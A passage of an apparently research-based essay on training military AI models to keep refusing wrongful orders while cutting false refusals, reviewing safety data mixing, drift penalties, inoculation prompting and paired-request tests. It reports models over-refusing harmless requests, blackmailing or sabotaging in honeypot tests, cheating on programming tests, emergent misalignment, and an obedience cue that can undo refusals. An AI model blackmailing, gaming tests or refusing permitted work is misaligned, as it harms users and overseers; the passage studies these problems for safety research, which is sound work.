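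The majority's view makes some practical sense. To a pilot who needs an answer within ten seconds, an honest refusal may be as useless as a sabotaged system. This is a reason to make refusals predictable as well as open. The medic in Glenn's survey had told his platoon that he would not fire, so the others could plan around him. A developer could state in advance which orders a model will refuse, and the military could test this before relying on the model. Such a promise is easier to keep for a narrow set of plainly criminal orders than for everything a model might find objectionable.

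A model that only declines cannot prevent a usurper from retraining it. Even so, under the constitution, if someone takes control of Claude illegitimately, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but should not deceive them or resist retraining or shutdown. Allowing it to fight back might stop some coups, but it would also allow a model with mistaken values to fight a legitimate government it had wrongly judged illegitimate.

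## Training designs that preserve refusal

A developer who wants a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests usually doesn't want it to carry out more wrongful ones. Researchers have tried several ways to train a model for new work while preserving its refusals. Most of these methods keep harmful answers rare, but some do so by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, which would not help an army that already complains of false refusals.

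### Mixing refusals into later training

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the new training data. Unlike ordinary examples, these penalise a model that stops refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models often responded safely to about 95% of harmful requests when refusals made up only about 5% of the fine-tuning data.

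Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested two safeguards on two older chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model in turn on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. In some runs they added the same 500 safety examples to every task: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. Other runs penalised the model for drifting from the original model's outputs, or combined both safeguards.

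The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| | Harmful requests answered | XSTest requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| Original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| After three tasks, no protection | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| With safety examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
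| With drift penalty | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| After three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| With safety examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| With drift penalty | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

The safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers, and the models learned the three tasks about as well as they did without the examples. But the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests that Mistral refused rose from 13% to two-thirds, which a developer would miss by checking only harmful answers and task scores.

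The examples made Mistral more cautious, but they also improved its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If we treat every harmful request it did not answer as a refusal, its d′ rises from 1.6 to 2.9 using XSTest and from 1.1 to 1.9 using OR-Bench-Hard. For Llama, which was already cautious, d′ falls slightly using XSTest and rises using OR-Bench-Hard.

Adding more harmless requests that look harmful to the safety training data reduces false refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised their share of Mistral's safety examples from 30% to 50%, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points and harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger drop in false refusals in a model with 8 billion weights. After training on difficult harmful requests alone, the model refused 74–84% of harmless requests written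 in the style of an attack. When the training data also included an equal number of such harmless requests, it refused 30–51%. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another, but false refusals fell enough that d′ improved in both.

The harmless training examples have to resemble the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 248 harmless examples built from the wording of the harmful training requests gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Ordinary instructions seldom contain the words that trigger refusals, so they cannot teach a model that those words often appear in harmless requests.

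Adding more safety data is not a reliable solution. In *DataRx* (2026), models trained on maths problems gave fewer harmful answers as the share of safety data grew, but they generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, adding more examples sometimes even increased harmful answers, possibly because the model learned the particular harms in that dataset instead of a broader idea of harm. An army that added safety data to its training would therefore need to include examples of wrongful military orders, not just the usual requests about bombs and fraud.

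### Penalising drift from the original model

Developers can also hold a model close to its earlier behaviour without showing it any refusals. In its simplest form, the training minimises

L = L_task + λ·D(new, old)

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the new examples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for each token differ from the original's and is zero if they are identical. The weight λ sets how much drift costs. If λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and if it is very large, the model barely changes.

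Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied a similar penalty, based on squared differences, to their 500 safety examples. It kept Llama's harmful answers at 4.9% without increasing false refusals on XSTest. This is the best result in the table for a model that already behaves well.

The penalty also preserves a model's existing faults. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests before the training and almost as many afterwards. Llama refused 72% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard before the training and about as many afterwards. The penalty would therefore work against a developer who wants to reduce false refusals.

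*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models to refuse harmful political requests. It avoids part of this problem by teaching refusals directly and penalising drift from the original model only on harmless requests. A military developer could do the reverse, training the model to answer legitimate questions and penalising drift only on wrongful orders. That should reduce false refusals while preserving refusals of wrongful orders, if the original model handles such orders well and the developer has a good collection of them.

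A drift penalty can also stop a model from learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad legal advice, after which 25.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A penalty of λ = 0.1 reduced this to 2.2%. They also tried the same penalty on harmless algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model solved 30–38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This was an extreme test, since the right answers contradict nearly everything the model had learned about arithmetic. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task that was also new to the model.

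Kaczér and colleagues got slightly better protection, without the damage to algebra, by adding 5% ordinary helpful examples to the training data. They chose examples to which the original model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The method may therefore prevent a change of character without preserving refusals, but the experiment did not measure whether refusals were preserved.

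Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that misalignment returns after a little more training without the penalty, so the protection lasts only as long as everyone who trains the model keeps applying the penalty.

### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Refusals that a model learns at the end of training may be easy to remove because that stage changes the model so little. Developers can instead start during pretraining, by filtering or rewriting harmful text and adding text that explains why some requests are dangerous.

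*Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining with models that had learned it only in fine-tuning. Both kinds gave few harmful answers at first. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. Harmful answers increased only slightly in the models with safety pretraining, but much more in some of the others.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, its base model continued 2.9% of harmful prompts in a harmful way, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. A variant of the method reduced this to 1.0%. A model can therefore acquire some restraint before it learns to follow instructions, but these results don't measure how well that restraint survives later training for compliance.

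The first paper reports that safety pretraining did not seem to make models refuse harmless requests more often, but the second gives two examples of the resulting model, SafeLM, refusing such requests. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because this was "not appropriate", and declined to design an advertisement for nappies because it would not help with children's products. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they are bad enough to justify measuring it.

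Pretraining is also the most expensive stage to repeat. A company that builds its own models can use this design, but a company that adapts a finished model for military work can only choose one whose developer has already used it.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to stop bad behaviour in training data from spreading to a model's other behaviour. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and remove it afterwards. Jose and Stastny used a version of this by telling a model that cheating on its programming tests was acceptable.

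Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by narrowing the gap between the model's existing behavior and the behavior in the training data. Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of the same idea. If the data show a bad trait 90% of the time and the model normally shows it 5% of the time, ordinary training has to raise the trait by 85 points. If the instruction already brings the trait out 80% of the time, training with it has to add only 10 points. If only half of that increase carries over once the instruction is removed, the model ends up showing the trait about 10% of the time. The mathematical model implies that an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the trait, and Wichers and colleagues found that it does.

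When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal, medical and security advice and on insecure code, an average of 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Inoculation prompting reduced this to 11.5%, and the drift penalty reduced it to 1.6%. Inoculation worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. It also interfered little with learning, since the smaller model still learned the swapped-symbol algebra.

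The main danger is that the right cue can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still misbehaved in normal use, though very rarely, and that some contexts might make them misbehave more. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes research in which fixed training prompts made both good and bad traits depend on features of the prompt. A model might then refuse a harmful request only when the prompt resembles those used in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a removable set of extra weights that produce the bad trait during training. The basic version strongly suppresses that trait, but the model also keeps less of what the developer wanted it to learn.

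For compliance training, the equivalent instruction, given only during training, might tell the model to answer every request without objection. The model could then learn to obey in response to that instruction and go back to refusing when it is absent. But anyone who knows the instruction could use it to make the model obey again, much as Qi and colleagues used an instruction to be obedient when they tested their fine-tuned models.

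### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* in 2024. Developers first show a model the company's written safety rules and have it use them to reason about various requests. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it has to learn the rules. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the rules. Training a model to reason about which rule applies should make its refusals depend on what a request would do rather than on alarming words.

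*Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model write general rules for how it handles safety-related requests, then trains it with reinforcement learning to follow them. The model's responses became more consistent with its rules, and false refusals did not increase. This addresses the gap between judgement and action that defines a bypass, but it depends on the quality of the rules, since a model that wrote and followed the rule "obey any officer" would also be consistent.

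*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is the most direct comparison of training methods, and its results are less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with 8 or 9 billion weights to refuse, using plain imitation, imitation of reasoning that justifies each decision, and preference tuning. Training on reasoning changed how all three models computed a refusal. But no method spread refusal widely enough through the model to make it robust while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable with small edits.

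The source of the reasoning also matters. *ThinkSafe* trains models on safety reasoning they wrote themselves. When a DeepSeek model was trained on Qwen3-8B's reasoning instead, its safety improved by 25.3%, but it became noticeably worse at other reasoning tasks. The same happened whenever the researchers swapped examples between these larger models. They also tried having a small Qwen model write its examples with extra reasoning steps instead of a direct refusal. They suggest that this may weaken the safety constraint.

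The written reasoning also may not always determine the model's decision. Ri and colleagues could often predict from the first reasoning token whether a model would refuse. If the same is true of models trained on written rules, that training may change their first reaction more than their deliberation. It would still be useful, but it would protect less against unfamiliar kinds of wrongful orders.

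### Training on explanations of values

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets some firm rules but mostly explains how Claude should behave and why. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word document in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Claude helps turn the constitution into training data by writing documents about it, conversations in which it might be relevant, and answers consistent with it.

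In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested such data at Anthropic. Their main tests were *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

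The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in the earlier and new responses, but in the new ones it explained its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

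A third set reached a similar level with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This result is more impressive because the model had not practised the kind of situation in the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training.

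Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But that training encourages the same behavior as the documents, so training that rewards a model for answering everything would be a harder test.

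The honeypots also differ from a wrongful order, since in most of them nobody tells the model to commit blackmail. It has a goal and finds a bad way to reach it. The percentages count only misconduct, so they don't show whether the trained models also became more reluctant to do legitimate work. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good responses helped more when the prompt in the training example had told the model to be ruthless. These examples are closer to the soldier's case. Unlike inoculation prompting, which pairs a bad instruction with bad behaviour, they in effect give the model practice in disobeying a bad instruction.

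### Do reasons work better than rules?

The Anthropic results suggest that giving reasons helps, but the two sets of honeypot responses differed in more than their reasons. The added instruction that worked best also told the model to be "deeply opposed to deception" and to leave final decisions to humans, so the responses it produced may have taught a firmer commitment as well as better explanations. A cleaner test would keep the requests and decisions the same and change only the explanation.

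*Refuse without Refusal* comes close. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the responses to the harmful requests. These responses were a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", a stock refusal with a reason, or a reason alone, for example that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. Reason-only responses count as refusals here because they don't provide what the user asked for. The following results are averages over the two harmful and two harmless test sets.

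| Response to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B: H | F | d′ | Mistral-7B: H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 97.5% | 54% | 1.86 | 97% | 45.5% | 1.99 |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 98% | 60% | 1.80 | 99.5% | 48% | 2.63 |
| Reason only | 96% | 34.5% | 2.15 | 95% | 24% | 2.35 |
| General reason | 97.5% | 37% | 2.29 | 96.5% | 26% | 2.46 |
| Reason that names the request | 95.5% | 24% | 2.40 | 93% | 16% | 2.47 |

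Training on reasons alone roughly halved false refusals compared with training on a stock refusal followed by a reason. The paper concludes that stock refusals make it harder for models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The d′ values support this for Llama but not for Mistral, where the drop from 2.63 to 2.35 depends on rounded figures very close to 100% and may not be real. Naming the request in the reason also cut false refusals but hardly changed d′, so it mostly raised the threshold for refusing.

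Adding a reason after a stock refusal did not reduce false refusals in either model. Repetition seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 71% without it, even though the phrase is not a refusal. In another experiment, they used stock refusals only for harmful requests containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, apparently because Llama had learned to connect the word with the stock refusal.

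The reasoning of the graders that developers use for training can also degrade. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that graders trained only to reach the same verdicts as people came to justify those verdicts with superficial shortcuts. Training the graders on people's reasons as well made their reasons 12.1% more consistent with human ones on familiar material, but only 1.4% more consistent on new material.

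Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, compared giving models reasons with giving them rules, by changing their prompts rather than their training. In more than 600 simulations, ten copies of a model talked in a group while a scripted facilitator pushed them towards sexual talk, shaming and exclusion. Depending on the condition, the copies received no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as thoughtful and empathetic people. All of them also received a separate prompt about alignment, so even the copies with no ethical instruction had some guidance.

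Fukui mainly measured *dissociation*, a gap between what a model writes in private and how it behaves in public. In Llama 3.3 70B, working in Japanese, bare rules increased dissociation by 0.80 standard deviations and adding reasons reduced it by 0.68. Llama in English did not show this pattern, and neither did GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Sonnet, dissociation was highest with reasons and lowest with the description of good character, but none of the planned tests on Sonnet was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

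These dissociation scores are hard to interpret because they rise when a model writes more private thoughts, makes more protective remarks and talks less about sex, which could equally describe a model that is behaving well. The models' phrasing is more informative. GPT-4o mini generally repeated its instructions more than the other models did, but it used far fewer phrases that suggest weighing alternatives or other people's viewpoints. In English, Sonnet used about four times as many of these phrases per 1,000 characters. Counting phrases is a crude measure of deliberation, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's values by how well it recites them.

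There is therefore good evidence that training models on reasons helps them avoid misconduct in new situations, and weaker evidence that it helps them distinguish between requests. Giving the reasons in a prompt has no consistent effect across models.

### Testing with paired requests

None of these comparisons settles how well a design protects discrimination, because the result depends on which harmless requests the researchers use. After training on three unprotected tasks, Llama-3-8B's d′ falls from 3.24 to 2.11 when the harmless requests come from XSTest, but rises from 0.98 to 1.52 when they come from OR-Bench-Hard.

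A better evaluation would use pairs of requests that look alike, only one of which is wrongful. For a military model, one pair might be:

- *Legitimate:* "Write a fire order for the four men in the courtyard. They have rifles and are shooting at our patrol."
- *Wrongful:* "Write a fire order for the four men in the courtyard. They have surrendered and are sitting under our guard."

A model that refuses only the second request has distinguished it from the first. One that refuses both may be reacting to the words "fire order". One that writes both orders has either failed to detect the difference or detected it and complied anyway.

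A model could still pass this pair by refusing any request that contains "surrendered". Other pairs should use that word in both requests, with a truck taking the men to a prisoner camp in one and to an execution in the other. Some published pairs lack this control. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request to "embezzle funds" without getting caught with a request to handle an employer's funds honestly, and a simple word filter could separate the two. It also includes a series of similar requests at five levels of severity, which would help locate a model's threshold for refusal.

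*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes how Claude agents wrote many pairs of harmful and harmless requests, starting from a pool of 183,660 harmful ones. The researchers banned giveaway words such as "illegal" and "untraceable" from the harmful side, and counted how often each remaining word appeared on only one side. Half of the pairs differed by seven words or fewer. A separate check flagged 5.3% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. For military requests, people who know the law of war should do this check, because a model's mistakes about the law could otherwise end up in the labels.

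The researchers would then give the same pairs to the original model, to a copy trained for compliance without any protection, and, for each protection, to a copy whose compliance training includes it. They would also test a copy given the same amount of unrelated training, to see how much of any change comes from compliance training itself. They should not train any of the models on the test pairs.

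With enough pairs of requests, comparing d′ before and after compliance training would show whether the training had damaged the model's ability to tell wrongful requests from legitimate ones or only raised its threshold for refusing. If the original model refuses 92% of the wrongful requests and 18% of the legitimate ones, its d′ is 2.32. The margin of error is about ±0.15 with 1,000 pairs but would be about ±1.2 with 15, so a fall to 1.50 measured on 15 pairs could easily be due to chance.

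Testing each model under several system prompts would make the result more secure. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the average c of their models was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. Each prompt gives a different pair of values for H and F. If discrimination stays the same, these points should lie along one curve,

H = Φ(z(F) + d′)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the reverse of z. Compliance training that only raises the threshold moves the model along its curve. Training that weakens discrimination moves it to a lower one.

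Paired requests can be informative even when a model complies with both. Dong and colleagues built questions in which the same tool is right in one situation and wrong in another, and compared the probabilities models gave to "yes" and "no" as well as their final answers. A model that ignores the situation gives about the same probabilities for both questions. A model that considers the situation but is too permissive may say "yes" to both, but it still gives "yes" a higher probability when the tool is right. The same comparison on the two fire orders would show whether a model that writes both is closer to refusing the one against prisoners than the other.
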